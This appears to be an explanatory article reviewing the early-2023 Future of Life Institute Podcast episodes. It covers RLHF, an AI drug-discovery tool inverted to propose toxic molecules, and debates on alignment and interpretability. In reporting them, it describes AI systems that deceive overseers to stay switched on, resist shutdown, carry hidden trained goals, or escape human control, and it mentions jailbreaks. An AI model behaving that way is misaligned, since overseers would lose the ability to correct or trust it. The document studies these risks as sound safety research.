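# The Future of Life Institute Podcast, January to March 2023

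## The podcast after ChatGPT, and its first guest of 2023

The Future of Life Institute Podcast is a weekly interview programme about technologies that could transform or endanger human civilisation, especially artificial intelligence. It published thirteen episodes with six guests between 5 January and 30 March 2023. The first episode came out five weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. By the last, the institute had called on AI laboratories to pause training their largest systems.

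The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which publishes the podcast, is a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, biotechnology, nuclear weapons and climate change. It makes grants, does educational outreach, and advocates at the United Nations, in the US government and in the European Union. Before 2023 it was best known in the field for the Asilomar AI Principles, an early set of guidelines for AI research and governance. Gus Docker hosts and directs the podcast. According to FLI's *Gus Docker* profile, his background is in philosophy and computer science at the University of Copenhagen.

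In this quarter the Future of Life Institute split each guest's conversation into two or three parts and released one part every Thursday, so an episode may have been recorded well before its release date. Connor Leahy's third part came out on 2 February, but he presumably recorded it before the first part came out on 19 January. If a guest doesn't mention something in that week's news, it may only be because it hadn't happened when they recorded. The dates below come from the institute's episode listing.

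| Date (2023) | Guest | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 5 January | Sean Ekins, head of a drug-discovery company | Dangers of AI drug discovery |
| 12 January | Sean Ekins | Regulating AI drug discovery |
| 19 January | Connor Leahy, head of the AI safety company Conjecture | What general AI would be, and how soon it might come |
| 26 January | Connor Leahy | AI safety and the fragility of the world |
| 2 February | Connor Leahy | Aliens, ethics, economics, the spread of ideas, education |
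| 9 February | Neel Nanda, researcher on the inner workings of AI models | What goes on inside neural networks |
| 16 February | Neel Nanda | Preventing an AI catastrophe by understanding those workings |
| 23 February | Neel Nanda | Mathematics, technological progress, ageing, personal values, generative AI |
| 2 March | Tobias Baumann, researcher on risks of extreme suffering | Artificial sentience and suffering on an astronomical scale |
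| 9 March | Tobias Baumann | Space colonisation and cooperation between AI systems |
| 16 March | Liv Boeree, former professional poker player | Destructive competition, beauty filters, game theory, institutions |
| 23 March | Liv Boeree | Poker, GPT-4 and the future of AI |
| 30 March | Lennart Heim, researcher on the governance of computing power | Computing power, data and algorithms |

Heim's second part followed on 6 April, just outside the quarter.

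### What ChatGPT was, and what its release changed

ChatGPT is a chat program built on a large language model. Such a model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. It learns from a huge body of text to predict what comes next. Software splits the text into words and word fragments called tokens. Given a sequence of tokens, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that came next in the text.

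Training reduces the loss, which is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the correct token. With natural logarithms, the loss on a token is about 0.69 if the network gave the correct token a probability of 0.5, and about 4.6 if it gave it 0.01. To write, the program picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

This procedure does not specifically train a model to give helpful or true answers. A model that has only learned to continue text may respond to a question with five more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. OpenAI addressed this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People first write good answers to sample requests, and the model trains on these. They then rank several of the model's answers to the same request, and a second network, the reward model, learns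 from the rankings to predict which answers people will like. In the last stage, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

In early 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a model with 1.3 billion parameters, tuned in this way, to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. ChatGPT had the same kind of tuning. Peters (2023), in *AI and the Future of Humanity*, writes that it was made using both supervised and reinforcement learning and was released on 30 November 2022.

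Most of the technology behind ChatGPT was therefore not new. Developers had been able to use GPT-3 since 2020. ChatGPT's release let anyone with a browser try such a model for free, by typing in ordinary language. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reported a million users within five days. Jim Rutt, a guest on the podcast Clearer Thinking, recalled people noticing at once that this model could summarise and rewrite documents and answer questions about them, whereas earlier ones had managed only a surprising but unreliable imitation. Rutt attributed the improvement to a nearly tenfold increase in size. However, OpenAI never published the size of the model behind ChatGPT, and the result of Ouyang and colleagues suggests that much of the improvement came from the tuning.

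RLHF is also a method of *alignment*, researchers' term for making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. Its weakness is that the reward model learns what raters approve of, and raters can approve of a confident answer that is wrong. This is a nuisance in a chatbot, but much of the worry in the later episodes concerns systems so capable that people could no longer tell a good answer from one that only looks good.

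A system of that order is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people. The definition is imprecise, as Leahy pointed out in the Future of Life Institute's *Connor Leahy on AI Progress, Chimps, Memes, and Markets* (2023), where he called AGI "ultimately a marketing term" and offered two versions. On the weaker one, an AGI can learn any task to human level with a reasonable amount of computing and effort. Leahy liked to argue that GPT-3 already met that standard, since most office work can be recast as turning one sequence of symbols into another. His stricter version used AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. An AGI in this sense would invent AlphaFold when faced with the protein problem, even if it could not match AlphaFold's predictions itself. Docker concluded that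 AGI had already arrived under some definitions but was a long way off under others. A forecast of when AGI will arrive therefore means little unless the forecaster specifies a definition.

### The ChatGPT episode that came before the quarter

None of the thirteen episodes was mainly about ChatGPT. FLI had already covered it in *Anders Sandberg on ChatGPT and the Future of AI* (2022), which came out on 15 December, fifteen days after ChatGPT's release. Hear This Idea's *Anders Sandberg on Exploratory Engineering, Value Diversity, and Grand Futures* (2023) introduced Sandberg as a researcher at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute with a doctorate in computational neuroscience. FLI published a timestamped list of questions for its episode, but the transcript is still marked "Coming soon". The list shows what seemed worth asking in ChatGPT's third week, but not Sandberg's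 answers, which are in the recording.

The longest segment with a marked end, nearly ten minutes, covered whether AI would continue to surprise people. Another eight minutes covered how language models fail. The first failure users encountered was that the model made things up. It would state a false fact, or cite a book that did not exist, as fluently as it stated a true fact. One would expect this from training on text prediction, which rewards plausible continuations. Where the training data are thin, a plausible falsehood and the truth look much alike. On Clearer Thinking, Rutt said ChatGPT could recount George Washington's life about as well as a history book, and he contrasted this with asking it for a biography of Jim Rutt.

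A shorter part of the conversation dealt with language models trained on their own output, a question that seemed idle in 2022 but soon became a research topic. As model-written text spreads over the web, later models will learn from it. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024 that if each generation of a model trains only on text from the one before, rare words and unusual cases disappear first, and the output eventually becomes nonsense. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same year that keeping the original human text in the mix largely prevents this decay. Laboratories probably do something closer to this, since nobody is proposing to discard the human text.

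The next five minutes were about whether language models understand anything. Sceptics hold that a system trained only on words, without access to the things they refer to, can learn only which words go together. The reply is that predicting the next word well enough requires some model of what the words describe. For example, working out who committed the crime helps in predicting the last line of a detective story. The sceptics' argument concerns what such training could teach in principle, so better chat transcripts do not settle it. Evidence from inside the networks, which Nanda studies, can bear on it more directly.

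The final item on the list reads as a thesis: "AIs should be uncertain about values." The computer scientist Stuart Russell made the best-known case for this idea. A machine that is certain it has the right goal has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, because it can't achieve the goal while off. Now suppose its goal is to serve human wishes, but it is uncertain what they are. If someone tries to switch it off, that is evidence that it was about to do something unwanted, so it has a reason to let them. The argument's weakness is that a machine that became certain of human wishes, rightly or wrongly, would lose this reason to defer. Also, no one knows how to build this kind of uncertainty into a large language model, which has no component where its goals are explicitly specified.

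Sandberg discussed reliability again when he returned in July 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *What Happens After Superintelligence?* ends with him discussing how hard it is to design reliable AI systems while the technology and the world around it are changing fast.

### Sean Ekins and the search for toxic molecules

FLI's first podcast guest of 2023 was Sean Ekins, whose AI work had nothing to do with chat. He runs Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small firm in Raleigh, North Carolina, that develops software for finding medicines. Emilia Javorsky, a physician and scientist who directs FLI's Futures Program, interviewed him in both of his episodes instead of Docker.

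The subject was an experiment that Ekins had published in March 2022 with Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos and Cédric Invernizzi in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. It began with an invitation to a conference that covered the misuse of AI for drug discovery. The conference was one of a series that the Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss federal institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, holds on how new technology might affect such weapons. *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* summarizes the experiment in one line: "A thought experiment evolved into a computational proof."

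One part of the company's system proposes new molecules, and the other predicts how each would behave in the body. Normally the software scores molecules higher if they look likely to treat a disease and lower if they look poisonous. The team reversed the second rule, so that predicted toxicity raised a molecule's score, and ran the program on their own server. In under six hours it produced about 40,000 molecules that passed the threshold the team had set. Some were predicted to be more toxic than VX, one of the deadliest nerve agents ever made.

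Retellings have tended to overstate this result by omitting that the toxicity was only predicted. Patja, Sewell and colleagues (2022), in *Sean Ekins and Filippa Lentzos on a Teachable Moment for Dual-Use*, wrote of thousands of new biochemical weapons, at least as toxic as VX. The blurb of the Future of Life Institute's *Sean Ekins on the Dangers of AI Drug Discovery* (2023) credits Ekins with discovering VX, which chemists had known since the 1950s and which the paper's figure uses for comparison. Ekins and his co-authors did not make or test any of the molecules, or examine whether anyone could make them. The toxicity figures are a model's estimates, which are least reliable for molecules unlike those in its training data, and a search for extreme toxicity will lead to such molecules. Some unknown share of the 40,000 would surely be harmless, unstable or impossible to produce.

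There is reason to take the list seriously, though. According to the paper, the program also generated VX and several other known warfare agents, none of which had been in its training data, so it had probably learned something true about what makes a molecule poisonous.

An attacker does not need a *new* nerve agent, since the old ones are lethal enough, and the hard part has always been making and handling them. Javorsky later made a parallel case about medicine in the Future of Life Institute's *What AI Companies Get Wrong About Curing Cancer*, arguing that the complexity of biology and poor data hold back cures more than a lack of intelligence does. By the same reasoning, better ideas alone do not produce a weapon. There is still reason to worry, because regulators and chemical suppliers watch for substances they already know, and a supply of unfamiliar ones would make that harder. Ekins's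 company also had no weapons programme and needed none to get this far. In *The Impacts of Artificial Intelligence on Chemical Security*, Ekins (2024) wrote that it dates from 2015, has been funded partly by some twenty research grants and rents laboratory space in a university incubator.

The case also poses a different kind of problem from alignment, because Ekins's software did exactly what its operators wanted. Solving alignment, in the sense of making AI follow its users' intentions, would not reduce this danger, which comes from the users' intentions themselves. The remaining safeguard is to control who can use such tools, and with what data.

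That was the business of the second conversation. The topics of the Future of Life Institute's *Sean Ekins on Regulating AI Drug Discovery* (2023) run from ethical guidelines, through the balance between innovation and safety, to the safekeeping of dangerous chemical data. The longest part, almost eleven minutes, was Ekins's own story of raising the alarm. The 2022 paper had already set out some proposals:

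- Companies could offer their models through a controlled online service instead of handing out the software. The paper's precedent was GPT-3, which OpenAI had at first restricted to people on a waiting list.
- Researchers and firms could sign up to a code of conduct, along the lines of the existing Hague Ethical Guidelines for chemists.
- Universities could teach science students about misuse.
- Anyone who came across a dangerous application could report it to the authorities through a hotline.

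These measures are mild and all depend on goodwill. A controlled service restrains only the users of a company that chooses to run one, and others can build their own molecule generator because it is far smaller than GPT-3. Ethics training has the most effect on people who were already unlikely to make a poison. Patja and colleagues report that Ekins and Lentzos also discussed why governments need to act earlier on machine-learning software, which seems more proportionate to the problem.

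Javorsky also asked whether scientists should disclose dangerous discoveries. Ekins had answered that in practice by publishing the demonstration but withholding the list of molecules. The drawback of publishing is that every reader learns the trick is possible, including the people responsible for chemical security, who benefit from knowing. Some of them wanted to hear about it, and in July 2024 Ekins presented the work, under the title "The Dark Side of AI", at a chemical security seminar of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

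## Whether AI can be controlled or understood: Leahy and Nanda, January and February

Ekins's software did what its operators asked, but Connor Leahy was worried about software that stops doing so. He co-founded EleutherAI, a volunteer group that builds open language models, before starting Conjecture. He made his main argument in the Future of Life Institute's *Connor Leahy on AI Safety and Why the World is Fragile* (2023), released on 26 January. The episode's automatic transcript renders Docker's name as "Gus Stocker", so quotations from it may be a word or two off.

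Leahy wanted a narrow definition of alignment, because broad ones invite argument. He first described it as getting an AI to do what he wants, then narrowed this to "controlling a strong system using a weaker system", where the weaker system is a person.

Leahy's next argument did not depend on AI. He thinks modern societies absorb small and medium shocks well and large ones badly. He counted the 2008 financial crisis and COVID-19 as medium, and thought the last big shock was the Second World War. People build defences against the troubles of a typical day or year and neglect those that come once a decade or once a century, so a calm period is weak evidence of safety. He also gave examples of unnoticed gaps. An official in an unnamed government once asked colleagues what would stop a teenager from flying a drone loaded with dynamite through their large office window, and nothing would have.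 Anyone could have poisoned the medicine on a shop shelf for decades before someone put cyanide in Tylenol capsules in the Chicago area in 1982, killing seven people and inspiring copycats.

Such attacks are rare, Leahy said, because few people want to kill strangers, and most of those who do are not very capable and end up in prison. An AI system could remove both protections. He imagined one with an IQ of only 90 or 100 that has read every book, forgets nothing, runs at superhuman speed and exists in many copies. It is perfectly loyal to its user and has no scruples. If told to maximise someone's chance of becoming president, it might calculate that killing the incumbent would help, an option hardly any human adviser would consider. Leahy called this the "minimum viable catastrophe", meaning the mildest scenario that still ruins everything.

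Leahy's evidence was that people in security and intelligence told him they would have no defence. But the adversary he described to them had a hundred loyal agents as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann. That is a much stronger premise than an IQ of 90, so their alarm is weak evidence about the milder case. He also did not discuss what happens if the defenders have the same systems. Both of his small examples ended in a fix, since the government installed anti-drone defences and drug companies sealed their bottles. His argument therefore depends on the first AI disaster being so large that nobody can install a fix afterwards, which is possible, but he mostly assumed it.

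Docker asked whether the main worry was people with bad goals using tools such as GPT-3. Leahy replied that this was one of the *better* outcomes, and that he expected a catastrophe to come sooner and without a human villain. He expected companies to keep training larger models, and the loss to keep falling smoothly, as predicted. People would hand over clerical work and coding, and all would be benign "until very suddenly" the systems started doing things that nobody could explain. He gave GPT-4 as an example, nearly seven weeks before its release. Its loss was not much lower than GPT-3's, he said, but it could do many new things. He had told Docker in the 19 January episode that he had already seen the model.

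In that earlier episode he explained how a smooth curve can hide sudden changes. The loss is an average over everything a model predicts. Suppose it reflects 10,000 skills, and the model acquires each one abruptly at a different size. Each jump moves the average by about one ten-thousandth, so the curve looks smooth, but someone tracking a single skill sees it appear suddenly. Leahy added that no theory predicts which skill will appear at which size.

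Some of this suddenness comes from how researchers score models. If a task takes ten correct steps in a row, a model that gets each step right half the time will complete about 0.1% of tasks. At 80% per step it completes 11%, and at 95% it completes 60%. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued later in 2023 that many reported jumps came from this kind of all-or-nothing scoring, and that finer measurements showed steady progress. If so, careful testing could give more warning than Leahy expected. It would not remove the danger, because a model succeeds at a task such as breaking into a computer only if it completes every step.

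### The model with two favourite numbers

Leahy expected developers to respond to odd behaviour with more RLHF, which he did not think should be called an alignment technique. RLHF stores the raters' judgements as slight changes to billions of numbers, and nobody can tell from those changes what goals the model has learned. Leahy compared this to an alien who studies humanity and then announces that what people really like is some word no human has ever heard.

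His example came from Conjecture, where researchers asked two GPT models for a random number and compared the probabilities each gave to the possible answers. One model spread its probability fairly evenly, with 42 slightly more likely. The other, which OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions, put almost all of its probability on two numbers. OpenAI presumably had not intended this. Leahy guessed that something in the approved answers happened to favour those numbers, and he asked what else the same training might have put into the model.

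Leahy added that Conjecture had been wrong to think RLHF produced the second model, at least if OpenAI was telling the truth. The model was probably text-davinci-002, which OpenAI said it had trained to imitate human-written answers and the model's own highest-rated answers. Human approval still shaped that model, so Leahy's general point still holds, but the example is not evidence about reinforcement learning in particular. He also said that newer models no longer had the problem.

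Docker took the example to show how random goals could arise in an AI. I think that goes too far if a "goal" is something a system plans to achieve. A model that keeps answering with the same number has a habit, and nothing suggests that it would act to protect that habit.

### Slowing down, and who would do it

Docker asked whether humanity could solve the problem at all, given that nuclear plants and biological laboratories still have accidents despite strict rules. Leahy said no law of physics ruled it out, but he expected failure. He said developers can learn from mistakes with early versions, but the first system strong enough to escape control has to be right the first time. He compared this to Los Alamos. As he told it, a calculation three days before the first atomic test gave a 30% chance of igniting the atmosphere, and the scientists went ahead anyway.

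The historical record does not support this. Edward Teller raised the possibility in 1942, and Hans Bethe soon calculated that it would not happen. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller reported in 1946 that heated air would lose energy to radiation faster than nuclear reactions could supply it. The best-known figure, three in a million, comes from Pearl Buck's 1959 account of an interview with the physicist Arthur Compton, who said he would have stopped the project if the risk had been higher than that. Leahy's figure is 100,000 times higher. He is still partly right, because the physicists did risk everyone's lives on a calculation they could not test beforehand.

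Leahy thought the sensible response was for everyone to see the danger and not build AGI. Docker objected that if DeepMind and OpenAI slowed down, less scrupulous companies would take the lead. Leahy answered that in a sensible world the others would stop too. In the real world, he thought only the top laboratories mattered if AGI was near. He half-jokingly put the chance of AGI arriving within four or five years at 30%. He said one could talk to the heads of second-tier American companies such as Facebook, and that they would obey the US government. He thought China was "so far behind" that it was irrelevant, because bureaucracy and ideology held back its science and many of its best researchers left for the United States. He allowed that China would matter if AGI took longer.

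His dismissal of China is harder to defend now. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model of the same kind that anyone could download. In late 2026 the best Chinese models were still behind the best American ones, but only by months. With a gap this short, American companies that paused alone could lose their lead within a year. Docker's objection is therefore stronger now than when he made it.

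Leahy thought the US government could stop AGI by ordering companies not to build it, but he was "very skeptical" of governments trying to slow it down, because he considered them incompetent and internally inconsistent. He thought laboratories were easier to coordinate because there were so few. He expected intelligence agencies to get involved within about five years anyway, so he wanted to talk to officials and help them avoid the worst choices, such as funding only military uses or letting the subject become a fight between left and right.

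Leahy did want public money for alignment research. He estimated that perhaps 200 people in the world worked on it full time, and he suggested that DARPA, the US military's agency for high-risk research, put $10 billion into it. He chose DARPA because nobody knew which approach would work, so someone had to fund strange ideas, and people forgive a military agency's failed projects more readily than a charity's. Docker objected that the money might make AI more capable, as critics say happened at OpenAI, and that "alignment" might become a buzzword that researchers attach to whatever they were already doing. Leahy conceded that most of the money would probably be wasted, but he still thought that a government that had started paying for alignment would be easier to steer than one that had not. This answers the worry about waste better than the worry about capabilities, since billions spent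 on stronger AI would further shorten the little time he thought was left.

Conjecture was a for-profit company. Leahy said that a start-up was currently the most likely way to get from nothing to a billion dollars quickly, and that relying on a rich patron was risky, as the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had just shown. Docker asked about windfall clauses, in which a company promises to share the profits if it builds AGI. Leahy called them "a cute marketing stunt", because nobody could enforce a contract against the owner of an AGI, any more than a medieval subject could enforce one against the king. Docker replied that a public promise might still be a useful first step. Leahy partly agreed. He said that some of the people behind such clauses were sincere and that he trusted them more for trying. Leahy's objection assumes that AGI would make its owner stronger than the state.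 If AGI arrived gradually, as a series of commercial products, courts could probably still enforce the clause.

By 2026 Leahy had left Conjecture to become US director of ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than people at almost everything. In Modern CTO's *Confronting Plummeting Birth Rates & Banning Superintelligence with Connor Leahy*, he said that trying to build it should be a crime even if the attempt fails, as with a nuclear bomb. He also wanted regulation of its precursors, above all AI systems that build better AI systems, and a way for the United States and China to check on each other. He now relies on governments, which he had distrusted, and on cooperation from China, which he had called irrelevant. Even in 2023, though, he had been surprised by how willing officials were to talk. He says that most of the politicians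 and staff he meets have never heard of superintelligence, and that over 80% of the people he talks to leave a half-hour meeting alarmed.

### Neel Nanda's method

Leahy's complaint about RLHF was that nobody can read what training has put into a network. Neel Nanda was trying to read it. He had studied mathematics at Cambridge and worked at Anthropic under Chris Olah, whom he credits with more or less founding the field of *mechanistic interpretability*. Its researchers work out which algorithms a trained network has learned. At the time of the Future of Life Institute's *Neel Nanda on What is Going on Inside Neural Networks*, released on 9 February 2023, he was an independent researcher living on grants. AXRP (2023), another AI safety podcast, announced that same week that he was about to join DeepMind.

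Docker suggested a comparison with brain science. Nanda thought people overrated the resemblance between networks and brains, and pointed out that networks are much easier to study. A researcher can record every number a network computes, replace five of them, and see what changes.

His first example used Docker's name. If "Gus Docker" appears early in an article and "Gus" comes up again later, a language model predicts "Docker". It does this using *induction heads*. These are attention heads, components that move information from earlier words to later ones. In the simplest version, one head marks each word with the word before it, so the first "Docker" is marked "came after Gus". When "Gus" appears again, a second head finds the word with that mark and makes the model more likely to predict "Docker" next.

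To find such parts, Nanda often starts with *direct logit attribution*. A logit is the score a model gives a possible next word before it converts scores into probabilities. Apart from a rescaling step, the score for "Docker" is the sum of one term from each component of the network. If three components contribute 3, 0.5 and −1, the score is 2.5, and the first is the one to examine. Nanda then colours a picture of the network by how "Dockery" each component is. This is only a first step, because it finds only the components that affect the output directly. In the example, it would pick out the second head but largely miss the first, which affects the output through the second.

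His other example was a small network that had learned clock arithmetic, in which 11 + 5 makes 4 because the count starts again after 12. A person would add the numbers and subtract 12, but the network had learned to treat each number as a rotation. On a 12-hour clock, 11 is 11/12 of a turn and 5 is 5/12. Together they make 16/12, or one full turn and 4/12 of another, so the answer is 4. This method suits a network, which works by multiplying and adding lists of numbers. It can store an angle as a sine and a cosine, and combine two angles with the school formula cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*.

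The same network bears on Leahy's forecast of sudden change. It first memorised its training examples, then much later abruptly began to get new sums right, which is called *grokking*. Once Nanda and his colleagues knew the algorithm, they could track the rotation machinery inside the network, and they found that it had grown gradually before the scores jumped. Examining a network's internals can therefore sometimes give a warning that test scores do not. However, they knew what to track only because they had already analysed the finished network, and it was tiny.

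Docker wondered whether larger models might solve problems in ways too complex for anyone to follow. Nanda was more worried that there might be no algorithm to find, just "a massive soup of statistical correlations" that happened to produce sophisticated behaviour. If there was an algorithm, even a very complicated one, he thought people might at least build simpler systems they understood and use those to study the harder ones.

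### From reading networks to making them safer

Nanda's main hope was to detect deception. He used a framework from Joseph Carlsmith, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, for identifying systems that are highly capable, make plans towards goals, and understand their own situation. Having resources and staying switched on help with almost any goal, so a system with all three traits might behave well to keep its operators' trust. People could then distinguish it from an aligned system only by examining its internal workings.

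He thought the third trait was less far-fetched than it sounded. When he asked ChatGPT what it was, it gave a coherent answer. When he asked it to write code to train a model like itself, the result would have worked with a little editing, except for the hard part of running it across thousands of processors. Generative AI came up again in the Future of Life Institute's *Neel Nanda on Math, Tech Progress, Aging, Living up to Our Values* (2023), a lightning round released on 23 February. The discussion of how it would develop over five years lasted about a minute, and a last question followed about how much AIs could achieve through a web browser. The institute has published the questions from that episode but no transcript of Nanda's answers.

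On 9 February Nanda described several degrees of success in interpretability. He said that with months of work by many researchers, it might already be possible to notice deception in a model like GPT-3, though not reliably. Better tools could allow dependable audits and show whether an alignment technique had changed a model's goals or only its behaviour, which Leahy said nobody could tell about RLHF. Nanda hoped that goals would be found in a few identifiable places in a network, but he said the field might have found such tidy structure only because it had picked easy cases. He also acknowledged that understanding models better could help companies make them more powerful. Leahy had a similar worry about military use, because someone in the defence industry had told him that a lack of interpretability was the main thing keeping the military from using AI widely.

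Months of work on one model is slow when companies keep releasing new ones. The Future of Life Institute's *Neel Nanda on Avoiding an AI Catastrophe with Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), released on 16 February, spent more than ten minutes on whether the field was fast enough and almost fifteen on how promising it was. Nanda's answers are only in the recording. A week earlier, he had said that making systems better was "much easier than making systems we understand". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that AI as a whole was ahead of efforts to interpret it, though he thought recent breakthroughs had given those efforts a real chance.

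Nanda's expectations had fallen by July 2025, when Rob Wiblin interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast. Nanda, who by then ran DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, said the ambition of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out" because networks had proved too messy. He had previously seen a low chance that the field would be an incredibly big deal, and now saw a high chance that it would be a medium one. He no longer thought it could guarantee that a model was not deceptive, since the parts nobody understood could always contain deception. He doubted that any other method could guarantee this either.

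He did report successes. Researchers at Anthropic had trained a hidden goal into a model and challenged several teams to find it, and most did. This is close to the audit he had hoped for in 2023, although these teams knew there was something to find.

Nanda had also become "a big convert to probes", which are much simpler than the circuit-hunting he described to Docker. A probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers at some point inside a model, with weights chosen so that the sum is high when, say, a request is harmful. His team tested probes on jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into helping with something it should refuse. The models often helped, but the probes could still detect from the models' internal numbers that the request was harmful. Wiblin cited a detection rate of 99.9%. Nanda said this was technically true but would impress people more than it should, because the probes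 detected harmful requests, not harmful intentions in the model, and few attackers had yet had the chance to try to fool them.

Probes take so little compute that they can run every time someone uses a model, and Nanda wanted them as one safeguard among several. He also had a tentative answer to Leahy's problem of a weaker system controlling a stronger one. If developers can be fairly confident that an early system is not sabotaging them, they may be able to trust the next generation more, though he added that they might not.

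## Suffering, competition and computing power: the March episodes

Tobias Baumann, the guest for the first two Thursdays of March, shared Leahy and Nanda's worry about what AI systems might do to people, but he also worried about what people might do to AI systems. He co-founded the Center for Reducing Suffering, a research nonprofit, and wrote *Avoiding the Worst*, a book. In the Future of Life Institute's *Tobias Baumann on Artificial Sentience and Reducing the Risk of Astronomical Suffering*, he defined his subject, suffering risks or s-risks, as worst-case futures with suffering on an astronomical scale, vastly more than has existed so far.

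Humanity could survive and prosper in such a future. One of Baumann's examples was a dictator who sets up a permanent worldwide regime, but another was a civilisation that spreads through space and continues factory farming. He gave examples reluctantly, because any single one sounds far-fetched and he thought most of the risk lay in scenarios nobody has imagined yet.

When Docker asked which technologies worried him most, Baumann named artificial sentience, meaning software that can have experiences such as pain. Anyone could copy such minds easily, so there could be very many of them, and they would have no power or political representation. People keep animals in factory farms because they want cheap meat, and a sentient AI assistant might be just as convenient to exploit. Even if most people cared, a few sadists with computers could do a lot of harm.

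Baumann thought artificial sentience was probably possible in principle but, like underwater cities, might never be built. He also noted that pain and pleasure help animals learn, whereas a language model learns by predicting words. That difference does not prove that a model feels nothing, but animals are the only known case of sentience to reason from. He considered it very unlikely that the models of early 2023 were sentient, and rather unlikely that models would be in the next 20 or 30 years, provided AI progress did not speed up much, a condition that progress since then has put in doubt.

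Docker raised the opposite mistake. Companies might sell artificial friends designed to seem conscious, and people would then waste resources caring for programs that feel nothing. Baumann worried less about the waste than about false alarms, which could lead AI researchers to ridicule the question of whether programs can feel. The Google engineer Blake Lemoine had raised one such alarm in 2022, when he announced that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. Baumann wanted people to take precautions while the matter remained uncertain. Anthropic took a few such precautions in 2025, when it started a research programme on the welfare of its models and let some of them end abusive conversations.

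### Can anyone know what reduces suffering?

Docker wondered whether there was too much suffering to do anything about. Farmed and wild animals already suffer in enormous numbers, and an infinite universe might contain infinite suffering. Baumann replied that helping a thousand beings matters just as much even if a trillion others remain beyond reach. His reply holds even in the infinite case, because he was counting the difference an action makes, not the suffering that remains.

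Docker's harder objection was that nobody knows which actions reduce suffering centuries from now. Baumann agreed that the future is hard to predict and that later generations can undo what this one does, but he thought the number of future beings could make up for the uncertainty. Suppose an action affects *N* beings, with probability *p* of helping them and *q* of harming them by the same amount. Its expected value is proportional to *N*(*p* − *q*). If the future holds a billion times as many beings as the present, an action that affects them all with *p* − *q* of one in a million has a thousand times the expected value of one that is certain to help every being alive today.

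However, the calculation only works if *p* is larger than *q*. If nobody can tell which is larger, a bigger *N* only raises the stakes. Docker asked what someone in the thirteenth century might have done with premature certainty about how to prevent future suffering. Baumann answered that Enlightenment writers on democracy and the rule of law had good reason to expect their ideas to help, and they were right. That shows the odds are not always even, but he picked the example with hindsight, and many people have been equally confident about ideas that turned out to be disastrous.

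Docker also worried that this reasoning leads to fanaticism, since a tiny chance of infinite happiness or suffering would outweigh everything else. Philosophers call a version of this problem *Pascal's mugging*, in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises a reward so large that even a minuscule chance of getting it seems to justify handing the wallet over. Baumann accepted that the risk was real. He recommended taking speculative ideas seriously "but also not too seriously", and he supported people who work on present-day suffering. This advice is sensible, but it provides no rule for when to stop multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous stakes.

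Docker suggested that people might start with short-term problems, because fields advance fastest when results come back quickly. Baumann doubted that those results would be relevant. Campaigners for an animal welfare law find out whether it passes, but that tells them little about suffering in a thousand years. Docker also asked whether research into artificial sentience might make it easier to create. Baumann said people should avoid research that does so, at least until there is enough moral progress to ensure that artificial minds are treated well. He most feared that the work would backfire through careless communication that dragged the subject into the culture war. For now he wanted more research and more people interested in the problem, so that a later generation would be better placed to act.

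### Space colonisation and cooperation between AIs

In his second episode, *Tobias Baumann on Space Colonization and Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, Baumann applied the same arithmetic to space. He argued that colonising other star systems could make civilisation a million or a billion times larger, so even today's forms of suffering would become an s-risk. A few outposts or asteroid mines would not matter much.

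He was not convinced that it would happen, though. He called Mars "a barren wasteland with weird gravity and no atmosphere" (it has a very thin atmosphere) and said Earth was far from running out of room. Docker suggested that even if people had nuclear weapons, engineered pandemics and AI under control, they might want insurance against natural disasters such as an asteroid or a supervolcano. Baumann said a bunker in Antarctica would be more hospitable than Mars even after a nuclear war, and that insurance justifies one outpost, not a colony on every planet. Baumann (2020) had already argued in *Thoughts on space colonisation* that space is more like Antarctica than the Americas.

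This explains why most people would stay at home, but it is a weaker reason to expect that nobody will expand. A single group that wanted territory and had self-copying machines could expand even if everyone else saw no point in it. Baumann was not confident of either outcome.

The longest part of the episode, about 17 minutes in the Future of Life Institute's outline, was on cooperative AI, the study of how AI systems can reach good outcomes when they deal with one another and with people. The field bears on s-risks because capable systems with conflicting goals might threaten each other, and one way to threaten a system whose goals include human welfare is to threaten to make people suffer. In 2018 Baumann had proposed giving an AI a *surrogate goal*, a harmless extra goal such as preventing the destruction of some worthless object. If the AI gave this goal as much weight as preventing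 human suffering, a blackmailer could threaten the object instead, and carrying out the threat would hurt nobody. The difficulty is giving the surrogate goal enough weight to attract threats without making the AI give in more often.

### Boeree's Moloch

Liv Boeree, the next guest, was interested in how people get into conflicts none of them wants. She was a professional poker player for most of her career and now makes films and gives talks about catastrophic risks. She calls destructive competition *Moloch*, after an ancient god associated with child sacrifice, a usage she takes from an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander.

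Her standard example is the beauty filter, software that improves a face in a photograph. When one user looks better with a filter, others look worse by comparison, so they use filters too. Nobody gains an advantage, and everyone compares themselves with faces that don't exist. She had discussed both Moloch and beauty in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Liv Boeree* in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and she returned to filters in the Future of Life Institute's *Liv Boeree on Moloch, Beauty Filters, Game Theory, Institutions, and AI* (2023).

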